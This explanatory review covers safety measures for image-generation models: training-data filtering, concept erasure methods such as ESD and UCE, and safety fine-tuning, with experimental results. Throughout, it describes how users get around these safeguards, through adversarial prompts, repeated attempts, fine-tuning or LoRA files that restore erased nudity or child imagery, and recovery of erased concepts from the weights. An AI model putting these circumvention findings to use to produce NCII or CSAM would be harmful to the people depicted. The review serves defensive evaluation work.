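Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) combines nudity with a real person's likeness. Removing photographs of particular people from the training data does little to prevent it, because a user can add a likeness after release by personalising the model with a handful of pictures. A developer who wants to prevent NCII by filtering therefore has to remove nudity.

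The most drastic option is to remove all images of people from the training data. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) did this in *GLIDE* for a small model that OpenAI planned to release. They collected several hundred million images and filtered out those containing people, along with some violent images and hate symbols. When they tried to make the model produce harmful images, it never generated a recognisable human.

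They then connected the model to a public program in which CLIP, trained on unfiltered images, guides the generator towards the prompt. Together, the model and CLIP did produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. CLIP seems to have been responsible, because using it to guide a different generator gave images of roughly the same quality. Filtering had worked on the model itself, but users could attach another component trained on unfiltered data.

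Few developers would accept a model that can't draw people. It would be no use for most advertising, fashion or storytelling, and Creţu and colleagues note that it would be far less general than any existing commercial or open model.

### Training one model on seven datasets

*No Safe Dose*, by Friedrich and colleagues, is the most direct test of how much a broad safety filter helps. The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images, 1.2% of which LlavaGuard had labelled unsafe. They deleted those images to make a clean dataset, and added duplicates of them to make two datasets with a higher share of unsafe images. They also made three smaller datasets. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on each, with the same design, settings and number of training steps.

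Every model generated 10,000 images from the same prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial (meant to elicit unsafe images). LlavaGuard classified the images.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Number of unsafe training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
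| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but with diminishing effect. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from 0% to 1.2% added about 4 percentage points to the share of unsafe outputs, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1.

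The difference came entirely from the adversarial prompts. With harmless prompts, all seven models produced between 0.5% and 1.5% unsafe images, and the model trained on the cleanest dataset did no better than the others. With adversarial prompts, the rate ranged from 18.3% for that model to 29.2% for the worst. The overall rates therefore depend on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts had been harmless, the overall rate for the model trained on the cleanest dataset would have been about 10% instead of 16.6%.

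Friedrich and colleagues put the benefit of filtering at about 10 percentage points under adversarial prompts. That figure compares the clean dataset with one containing 5% unsafe images, which they created by duplication. Filtering their original dataset would reduce the share of generated images that are unsafe by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%, a drop of 4.5 points.

This smaller gain seems to be real. The researchers repeated the training four more times on both the clean and the original data, and generated five sets of images from each model. Results for the clean data ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, but each of the five models trained on it had a lower average than every model trained on the original data. The other three classifiers gave different rates but ranked the models trained on 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe data in the same order.

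Filtering helped most with content that has a definite appearance. Deleting unsafe images from the training data reduced nudity from 4.5% of all output to 2.7%. Weapons and substance abuse fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, although they made up the largest share of the deleted images. Hateful content didn't fall at all, perhaps because an ordinary-looking scene can be hateful in context.

Felix Friedrich, the first author, is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which makes the open-weight Flux models and supplied some of the computing power. The company has a commercial interest in how much people expect of data filtering. The findings don't clearly favour the company, since they suggest both that filtering has little downside and that it isn't enough. The team has offered its models, images and labels to other researchers, who can use them to check the results.

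#### Share or number

A bigger dataset with the same unsafe share contains more unsafe images, so an ordinary comparison can't tell which of the two matters. Friedrich and colleagues separated them with two comparisons:

- **Same share, different number.** The datasets of 7.94 million and 1 million images were both 1.2% unsafe. Their models produced 20.6% and 21.5% unsafe images, a difference small enough to be chance.
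- **Same number, different share.** Two datasets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, once among 7.94 million and once among 1 million. Their models produced 20.6% and 26.2%.

The share therefore seems to matter more than the number. The smallest dataset was an exception. Training on it led to 23.5% unsafe output, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's lack of variety.

All the models trained for the same number of steps, on 25.6 million images each, counting repeats. A model whose data was 1.2% unsafe was therefore trained on unsafe images about 310,000 times, and one whose data was 9.6% unsafe, 2.5 million times. To test whether this exposure was the real cause of the unsafe output, the researchers trained another model on data that was 0.6% unsafe and then doubled its training time. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

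By then the extra model had seen unsafe images as many times as the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images, which scored 20.0% on the same prompts. The gap between their scores suggests that the share of unsafe images in the training data matters, not just how many times the model sees them. But the gap is only twice the margin of error of each score, and the extra model was trained only once.

If a model's ability to generate prohibited content depends on the share of prohibited images in its training data, rather than their number, a filter with a given detection rate should work as well on a billion images as on a million, even though it misses a thousand times as many.

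#### Why the clean model still produced unsafe images

The model trained on the clean dataset was given no images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe, yet 16.6% of its output was unsafe. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training images, so the researchers trained another model only on images that all four classifiers passed. Unsafe output fell only to 13.6%, which suggests that missed images explain at most a small part of the problem.

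Other AI models had generated the training images, which may have made them unusual. That seems unlikely to explain the result, because a model trained on 1.5 million filtered images from the web did worse, at 23.1%.

The text encoder explains more of what the model can still generate. The researchers replaced the usual encoder, T5-Gemma, with CLIP and then with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to disregard unsafe meanings.

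| Text encoder | Unsafe output, original data | Unsafe output, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Switching the encoder to SafeCLIP helped more than filtering the data, and doing both helped most. A developer has to choose the encoder before training because the denoising network learns to work with that specific encoder. Models without a separate encoder can't use this method.

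Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the remaining unsafe images to the denoising network combining individually safe parts. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it by ruling out alternatives and did not observe it directly. Some of the flagged images may also have been malformed rather than unsafe. When the clean model and the one trained on the original data were a quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged about 30% of the images from each, although neither could draw well yet. The researchers also found that it flagged images ruined by excessive fine-tuning.

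Chance also strongly affects whether a prompt produces an unsafe image. When each of 256 of the prompts was run 16 times on the clean model, 57% never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and about 40% did so on some attempts. A user who gets a harmless image may therefore get an unsafe one by running the same prompt again.

#### Quality and fine-tuning

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. The model trained on filtered data scored 28.1 on a standard comparison of generated images with real photographs, where lower is better, and the model trained on the original data scored 27.9. Measures of how well the images matched their captions and how much people would like them also stayed about the same. But this filter removed only 1.2% of the data, and an average score can hide changes to particular subjects, as it did when Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children.

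Further training reduced the benefit of filtering from 4 percentage points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,000 attractive images that none of the four classifiers labelled unsafe. The rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the clean model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original data.

The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, and therefore better at generating unsafe pictures too. People often fine-tune open-weight models for style or quality, and they could undo much of a developer's filtering without intending to.

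### Generating a concept that the filter removed

Creţu and colleagues asked how much harder it is to generate a child in combination with something else when a developer filters out images of children. They couldn't legally or ethically test this with CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a substitute. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can make it harder to tell whether the person is a child. The filter removed images of children but left other images of glasses, just as a real filter of this kind would leave adult sexual content.

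They tested their filtered and unfiltered CC3M and LAION-Face models. An attempt counted as a success if a human rater was at least slightly confident that the image showed a child wearing glasses.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, all of *n* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The researchers measured *r* and calculated how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of success. The filtered models required 12 attempts with CC3M and 9 with LAION-Face. Using software to search for more effective prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7, not counting the images generated during the search. The unfiltered models required only a few attempts fewer.

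Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of at least

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

The rate must also be below about 24%, because at a higher rate 11 attempts would have been enough. So after a filter had removed 94% of the images of children, more than one attempt in five still produced a child wearing glasses. To force a user to make 1,000 attempts, the filter would have to reduce the rate to about 0.3%. Even 1,000 attempts would be a modest obstacle to someone whose own graphics processor can make an image in seconds.

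#### Older children

Filtering the training data raised the average age that raters assigned to children in the generated pictures from about 7 and a half to about 15. The filtered models could still draw teenagers, who look much like adults, but had more trouble with young children.

The age shift matters because offenders often look for particular ages, and some American states punish material showing younger children more severely. Creţu and colleagues argue that a useful defence would make a model unattractive to offenders, even if it couldn't prevent every illegal image. By that standard, the shift is a partial success, although a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

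#### Fine-tuning and perfect filters

Fine-tuning removed almost all of this protection. After brief further training on images of children, the filtered CC3M model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The average apparent age fell to 11.3 and 9.9 years, respectively.

Filtering also made no significant difference to how well models could be personalised, a technique offenders use to make images of a particular child. Raters were about equally confident that the personalised models had depicted the right child, whether or not the original training data had been filtered. The test used few images and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a small effect.

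A better filter wouldn't solve the problem. To simulate a perfect one, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. Keeping a concept entirely out of the training data can evidently stop people who only write prompts, as it did with the model trained without images of people, but it doesn't stop anyone who can fine-tune the model.

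#### Limits of the substitute

Glasses are a common, simple object worn on the face. CSAM can involve whole bodies and poses, and may not show a face, so it might be harder for a model to compose than a child in glasses. But the test models were small and had relatively little training, and a commercial model would probably combine concepts better. Nobody can measure the net effect of these opposing differences without generating illegal images. The figure of 7 to 12 attempts is good evidence that a filter can leave a concept easy to generate, but it doesn't predict how many attempts an offender would need.

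### Comparing the two experiments

Friedrich and colleagues call data curation effective, while Creţu and colleagues conclude that it offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones. These conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies tested different filters and measured success differently.

| | Friedrich and colleagues | Creţu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
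| What the filter removed | Images that LlavaGuard considered unsafe | Images of children |
| Share of data removed | 1.2% | About 27% |
| Size of the original dataset | 7.94 million, all AI-generated | 2.3 million and 34.3 million, from the web |
| What the prompts sought | Nine kinds of unsafe image | A child wearing glasses |
| Who judged the output | Classifiers | People |
| Main measure | Share of images judged unsafe | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |

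The two studies disagree much less when their results are put on the same scale. Under adversarial prompts, Friedrich and colleagues' model produced unsafe images 22.8% of the time without filtering and 18.3% with it. By the formula above, someone choosing those prompts at random would need 12 attempts without filtering and 15 with it. Using SafeCLIP as well would raise this to about 27. In both studies, filtering reduced the rate of unwanted images, but a persistent user needed only a few more attempts.

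Researchers disagree about whether filtering works less well on larger datasets. Creţu and colleagues expect that it does, because a filter with a fixed detection rate misses more images in a larger dataset. They note that their LAION-Face model, which had more training data, needed fewer attempts than their CC3M model. But its data also contained a larger share of children after filtering, about 2.1% compared with 0.6%, so the result is equally consistent with Friedrich and colleagues' view that the share is what matters. Neither team trained on billions of images, so the question remains open for the largest commercial models.

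### Filtering as one layer of protection

For a hosted model, a small reduction in the success rate can matter more than it first appears, because other checks multiply its effect. Suppose a service checks every finished image and catches 90% of the unsafe ones. With the success rates above, a user would need about 130 attempts to get an unsafe image past the check if the model was trained on unfiltered data, and about 163 if the data was filtered. Filtering the data therefore adds 33 attempts, compared with 3 if there were no check. Most of the unsafe images generated during those attempts would also trigger a warning that could lead to a ban. This assumes that the check works equally well on images from both models. A user with several accounts could also spread the attempts between them.

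Nothing increases the effect of filtering when an open-weight model runs on a user's own computer. Three extra attempts take a few seconds, nobody else sees the failures, and fine-tuning can restore the capabilities that filtering removed. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers "no protection", which is fair for anyone prepared to fine-tune but too strong for people who only write prompts, since the filtered models gave them fewer successes and older-looking children.

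Data filtering is still harder to undo than a runtime filter supplied with the weights, which users can simply switch off. To undo it, someone has to collect images and train the model further. That may deter a curious teenager, but probably not an offender who already takes legal and technical risks to obtain CSAM. Only one person has to do this work, because everyone else can download the resulting LoRA file.

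## Suppressing concepts in the model's weights before release

Concept erasure changes the weights of a trained model so that it stops generating a chosen concept. It takes far less computation than filtering the data and training again, and users can't switch it off as they can a separate filter. Developers can also use it when they discover, after training, that a model generates something the policy forbids.

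### Training the model to avoid a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced one of the best-known methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs the concept's name but no pictures of it. The aim is to make images of the concept improbable:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here *x* is an image, *c* the concept, *θ\** the original weights and *θ* the edited ones. *P<sub>θ</sub>(x)* is the probability that the edited model generates *x*. *P<sub>θ\*</sub>(c | x)* is the probability, according to the original model, that *x* depicts *c*, and *η* sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two images, and assigns a probability of 0.9 that the first depicts a gun and 0.01 that the second does. With *η* = 1, the edited model should be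 90 times less likely to generate the first than the second.

The denoising network doesn't calculate these probabilities directly. But its noise estimate indicates how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable, so the researchers could turn the aim into a training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

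As before, *z<sub>t</sub>* is the noisy latent, *t* the time step and *ε* the estimated noise. The empty prompt is ∅, and *c* is now the encoded name of the concept. The bracketed term is the difference that the name makes to the original network's estimate. ESD trains the edited network to shift its estimate in the opposite direction.

Suppose a noise estimate has only two numbers. The original network estimates (2, 1) for an empty prompt and (5, 1) for "gun", so the word adds (3, 0). With *η* = 1, the target is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). With *η* = 3, it is (−7, 1), which pushes the picture much further from a gun.

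At each training step, the program uses the edited model to make a partly denoised image for the concept. It runs a frozen copy of the original network on that image twice, once with the concept's name and once without, and calculates a target from the two outputs. It then adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its output closer to the target. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each concept.

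The effect depends on which weights the developer changes. The prompt influences the image through the *cross-attention* layers. A version called ESD-x changes only these layers, which suits suppressing a named artist's style because other artists' styles stay mostly intact. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The researchers recommend ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

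"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested ESD-u on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 134 from version 1.4 after erasure. On this test, erasure worked better than the strict data filter used for version 2.0, which Stability AI's users had complained about, and it didn't require another training run of about 150,000 GPU-hours.

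Stronger erasure did more damage to the rest of the model. The researchers used the edited models to generate images of ten kinds of ordinary object and measured how often a classifier recognised the objects.

| Strength (*η*) | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in recognisable objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 10 removed about half of the remaining nudity but did almost five times as much damage to pictures of objects.

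### Calculating new weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues designed Unified Concept Editing (UCE) to change many concepts at once (*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, 2023). UCE calculates the new weights in a single step that takes less than a minute.

The text encoder turns each part of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the embedding by two matrices. One produces a key, which determines where in the image that part of the prompt has an effect, and the other produces a value, which determines what it contributes there. UCE changes only these two matrices in each layer.

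The developer makes a list *E* of concepts to erase and a list *P* of concepts to preserve, and chooses a replacement for each erased concept. For an artist's name, the replacement might be "art", and for nudity the researchers used an empty prompt. UCE then looks for the matrix *W* that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

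*W*<sup>old</sup> is the original matrix, *c<sub>i</sub>* the embedding of a concept to erase and *c<sub>j</sub>* the embedding of one to preserve. The target *v<sub>i</sub>\** is what the original matrix produces for the replacement. The first sum is small when erased concepts behave like their replacements, and the second is small when preserved concepts behave as before. This kind of problem has an exact solution:

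$$W = \Big(W^{\text{old}} S + \sum_{c_i\in E} v_i^* c_i^{T}\Big)\Big(S + \sum_{c_i\in E} c_i c_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad S = \sum_{c_j\in P} c_j c_j^{T}$$

Here *S* combines the embeddings of the preserved concepts, and *T* turns a column of numbers into a row.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how gun-like a thing is and one for how tool-like it is. "Gun" is (1, 0), "tool" is (0, 1), and the original matrix leaves every embedding unchanged. The developer wants to replace "gun" with "tool" and to preserve "tool". The first bracket of the solution is then the matrix below, and the second is the identity matrix, which has no effect:

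$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns "gun" into (0, 1), as intended. But it also changes the embedding of "nail gun", (0.6, 0.8), even though "nail gun" was on neither list. The last column of the table shows the result if the developer notices this, adds "nail gun" to the preserved concepts and recalculates *W*.

| Word | Original | After erasing "gun" | With "nail gun" also preserved |
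|---|---|---|---|
| gun | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| tool | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| nail gun | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.30, 1.10) |

No matrix can satisfy all three requirements, so the solution is a compromise. It restores half of the gun-like part of "nail gun", but it also leaves "gun" with 18% of its gun-like part and makes "tool" slightly gun-like.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room to change one concept without affecting others, but that room is limited. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists with little loss of image quality. When they erased 500, the standard quality score worsened from 14.5 to 72.4 (lower is better).

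The solution also requires the second bracket to have an inverse, which it lacks if the lists contain too few different concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives a version with an extra term that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

Sun, Yu and colleagues argue in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) that the collateral damage comes partly from the form of the edit. UCE in effect adds a correction to the matrix, which changes both the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In their experiments, a concept's meaning depended mostly on direction, and disturbing the angles degraded images in general. Their method instead rotates the whole matrix, which preserves the lengths and angles. It can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

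### Training on pairs of unsafe and safe images

In safety fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model on examples of what to generate in place of prohibited content. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues used this approach against offensive text inside images in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*. Newer generators can write legible words on signs and T-shirts, including slurs, and methods designed for nudity or violence do little to prevent this.

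The researchers collected 437 offensive words and had GPT-4 suggest a harmless alternative to each. They put the words into 218 prompt templates, such as one for a panda holding a sign. They generated an image from each offensive prompt, then regenerated it with the harmless word, reusing much of the first calculation so that the two images were almost identical apart from the writing.

They then trained the model to minimise

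$$L = \left\lVert w(t)\left(f_\theta(I^{u}_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)) - I^{s}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

*I<sup>u</sup><sub>t</sub>* is the unsafe image with added noise, *I<sup>s</sup>* is the safe image, and *τ(y)* is the encoded offensive prompt. *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the model's estimate of the clean image, and *w(t)* gives more weight to the steps at which writing in the image becomes legible. Training thus rewards the model for producing the safe image when it is given the noisy unsafe image and the offensive prompt.

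Using LoRA to change only the few layers that draw text made Stable Diffusion 3 alter offensive words by 3.6 more characters on average than before. Training all the attention layers instead raised the average by only 0.5 characters. The evaluation used 100 offensive words kept out of training to test whether the effect carried over to unfamiliar words, and people also judged images.

| Word in the prompt | What participants recognised | Before | After |
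|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Offensive text | 78.7% | 26.6% |
| Offensive, misspelled | Offensive text | 76.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmless | Readable text | 83.4% | 55.4% |

The training included no misspelled words, so the second row suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of words. But a third of the harmless writing that was readable before became unreadable, which is a serious drawback for anyone who uses the model to design posters.

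Some words were offensive only together with the picture, and none of the text classifiers that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged them. The researchers used such a classifier to choose their 437 words, so the training pairs probably contain few examples of this kind.

### Applying the methods to newer models

Most published tests of erasure use Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and some of the methods don't work on later designs. Kumar and colleagues could not apply ESD to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. UCE works on any model with the right kind of cross-attention matrices, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), but MACE, which combines UCE with LoRA, doesn't work on autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece.

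*Obliviate* (2026) adapts the idea behind ESD to three autoregressive models. Stronger erasure again tended to reduce image quality, but how much varied by model. Liquid stayed close to its original quality at moderate strengths, while EMU3-Gen lost a lot of quality when the erasure was strong. A developer therefore can't copy a setting from one model to another without testing it.

### Choosing what to erase

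ESD and UCE both require the developer to name the concept in text, and an obvious name can be too narrow. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, used ESD to erase "nudity" and found that the model's noise estimates changed considerably for "nudity" and "naked" but little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". On prompts that had always produced nudity before the edit, the model still produced it 20% of the time, and 76% when the researchers altered the prompts to defeat the erasure.

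Replacing the word in ESD's target with an embedding optimised to lie near the centre of the whole family of related words worked better, reducing the two rates to 6% and 26%. This helps when a developer has chosen a concept but doesn't know the best word for it, though the developer still has to supply a word to start the optimisation.

A policy against "shocking" content doesn't give the developer a suitable word to erase. "Shocking" describes a viewer's reaction, and people who want a picture of an open wound don't need to use the word. Erasing it might leave such pictures unchanged and alter how the model draws "shocking pink". There is little research on erasing concepts this abstract. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten objects and three art styles, but not ideas such as violence.

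The developer would have to turn "shocking" into a list of concepts to suppress. It could start with OpenAI's old explanation of the word, which mentioned bodily fluids and obscene gestures. But "blood" also covers surgery, nosebleeds and blood donation, so the developer would need to decide which of these to preserve.

UCE also requires developers to choose a replacement for each item. A wound could become healthy skin, a bandage or nothing in particular. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice "inherently subjective" even when the item is a single person. A developer who erases Barack Obama could replace him with "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and each would change the model's pictures differently.

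*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) argues that lists of words to erase leave gaps and can also remove too much when people or language models choose them. Its program instead searches the text encoder's vocabulary for words that affect the image generator's noise estimate in much the same way as the target. It then generates images for those words, and erases a word only if CLIP consistently finds the target in its images. When the target is "apple", the program keeps "fruit", because many pictures of fruit contain no apples.

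This could find words a developer would overlook. But for "shocking", CLIP would have to classify images as shocking or not, so the developer would be relying on a labeller's view of a disputed word, as in dataset filtering. Safety fine-tuning has the same difficulty. It can use examples instead of a name, but someone has to choose the shocking images and decide what an acceptable version of each would look like.

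### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing a concept by name can also weaken other concepts, even when the name is well chosen. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase ten kinds of object, one per model, a classifier's recognition rate for the erased object fell from 78% to 13% on average. For the other nine objects, it fell from 78% to 63%. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but reduced recognition of the others from 76% to 49%. Erasing "church" had the opposite problem, as the classifier still recognised 54% of the churches because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings.

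Removing a concept from a model's weights tends to impair similar concepts more than unrelated ones. Saha and colleagues give the example of an edit that removes "garbage truck" and also suppresses "tow truck". *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests for such effects by erasing "cat" and prompting the edited model for tigers and cheetahs, or erasing "goldfish" and prompting for guppies and koi.

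The broadest test, *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), evaluated five erasure methods on 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of inappropriate content. Most methods did more damage to concepts that looked like the erased one than to randomly chosen ones. The usual measure of image quality didn't reveal this damage, because it mostly stayed about the same or improved.

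Wei and colleagues also found that erasure made the models more likely to depict people as male and white, to varying degrees. OpenAI's data filters for DALL·E 2 had likewise reduced the number of women. A developer therefore needs to check for bias after erasing a concept, even one with no obvious connection to gender or ethnicity.

Chatthee and colleagues try to limit the damage by controlling how far each concept moves. Their training pushes an erased concept away from its old meaning only until the two are sufficiently different, and preserves a minimum share of its similarity to a more general concept. With a minimum share of 80%, if "nurse" starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "professional", it must stay above 0.72, and if "street performer" starts at 0.4, it must stay above 0.32. This method gave a better balance than earlier ones for celebrities, art styles and branded characters or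 products, but only matched the best of them for nudity.

### Whether the model still has the knowledge

A model that no longer draws guns on request may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may have lost only the usual connection between the word and that ability. The difference matters for open-weight models because users have unlimited time and full access to the weights, and can often recover erased concepts.

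Lu and colleagues describe two ways erasure might work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model could still draw it. In *destruction-based removal*, the prompt still steers the model in the same direction, but images of the concept have become so improbable that the model produces something similar instead.

The comparison covered seven methods. The table gives results for six, as the percentage of images in which a classifier found the requested concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to get better at drawing it, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

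| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, deliberate recovery | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All six methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. They differ in how well they resist the attempt to recover the suppressed concept, and the most resistant methods do the most damage to unrelated concepts. A developer who wants to release a useful model therefore has a reason to choose a method that mostly hides the concept.

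The distinction between avoidance and destruction isn't absolute, and no single test can show which one has happened. After erasure with STEREO, the concept still appeared in 6.3% of images in the test above but in 21.2% in another. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use several different tests.

*EMMA* supports the view that many edits are shallow. Most of the methods it covers were noticeably less effective at suppressing a concept when the prompt described it indirectly than when the prompt named it. Users may write such descriptions without trying to get round a safeguard, so this weakness also affects ordinary use.

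Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many separate features, such as one that responds to cats. They identified features that responded less to a concept after it was erased from the model. They then supplied the missing signal, without changing the weights or the prompt, to see whether the erased model would respond to it.

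Across six erasure methods and 13 concepts, objects and nudity returned most often in the edited models' images. A detector found nudity in 48% to 77% of images, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6% when the researchers supplied a random signal of the same size. Bicycles returned in every image for four of the five methods tested. Monet's style never returned, and Pikachu returned in at most a quarter of images.

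These figures don't directly measure how much knowledge remains. The signal came from the original model, so it may have supplied some information the edited model lacked. Some images also showed only the concept's texture or parts, such as fur without a recognisable cat. A different signal might have brought back the concepts that didn't return. The audit does show that a model can pass the usual tests and still be able to use information about an erased concept, including nudity, one of the concepts developers most want to remove.

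### Resistance to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless images can weaken an erasure, as it weakened data filtering. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used several methods to erase "gun" from Stable Diffusion, then personalised each resulting model by fine-tuning it on four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often the models produced guns before and after this fine-tuning, on a basic test and on one with adversarial prompts.

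| Method | Basic test, before | Basic test, after | Adversarial test, before | Adversarial test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Every method became less effective on both tests, although nobody had shown the models images of guns. Scores on a second adversarial test were less consistent, and ESD's improved, falling from 47% to 24%. The basic scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per test, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

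Two of these methods, ResAlign and SHACE, aim to keep a concept suppressed after later fine-tuning. ResAlign simulates fine-tuning while it erases the concept and looks for weights that will still suppress it afterwards. This works best if users fine-tune the model in ways similar to the simulation. After two types of fine-tuning that neither method had been prepared for, models treated with ResAlign produced guns 12% to 14% of the time on the basic test, and those treated with SHACE did so 4% of the time.

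Li and colleagues' SHACE controls where in the network a concept is erased. A cross-attention layer contains several *heads*, which process the prompt in parallel. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects and measured which heads kept producing similar output. Later fine-tuning tends to bring these stable heads back towards their original behaviour, so an erasure that depends on them is likely to fade. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes the edit elsewhere.

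Protecting heads clearly helped. Without it, the rate on the basic test rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning. But protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, held the rate to 4%, slightly below SHACE's 6%. Choosing stable heads made a difference mainly on the adversarial test, where fine-tuning raised the rate from 10% to 16% with SHACE and from 28–34% to 38–42% with the alternatives. Much of that gap existed before fine-tuning, so the heads' stability may explain only part of the benefit.

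All these experiments concern people who fine-tune a model for some other purpose. Someone who deliberately trains it on the erased concept is much harder to defend against, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar existing methods offer a general guarantee against this. For now, resistant weights can help keep a policy in force after ordinary customisation, but a developer can't rely on them to stop a determined user, who can also undo data filtering by training the model on the kind of material that was removed.

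### Black Forest Labs' tests of FLUX.2

Few companies have published results for safety training on their own open-weight image models. Black Forest Labs did so in February 2026 with *Capable, Open, and Safe*, which covers five versions of FLUX.2 with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The paper concentrates on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Black Forest Labs filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the training data for FLUX.2, working with the Internet Watch Foundation on the CSAM. After the main training, it fine-tuned the models over several rounds to suppress certain concepts, but it hasn't disclosed which concepts or how. FLUX.2 can also edit uploaded photographs, so the fine-tuning had to cover attempts to undress a real person in a picture as well as text-only prompts.

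Black Forest Labs commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, both direct and disguised, and people judged the resulting images. They counted an image as potential non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) if, for example, it showed an undressed person who was still identifiable. Black Forest Labs reports that its fine-tuning cut successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

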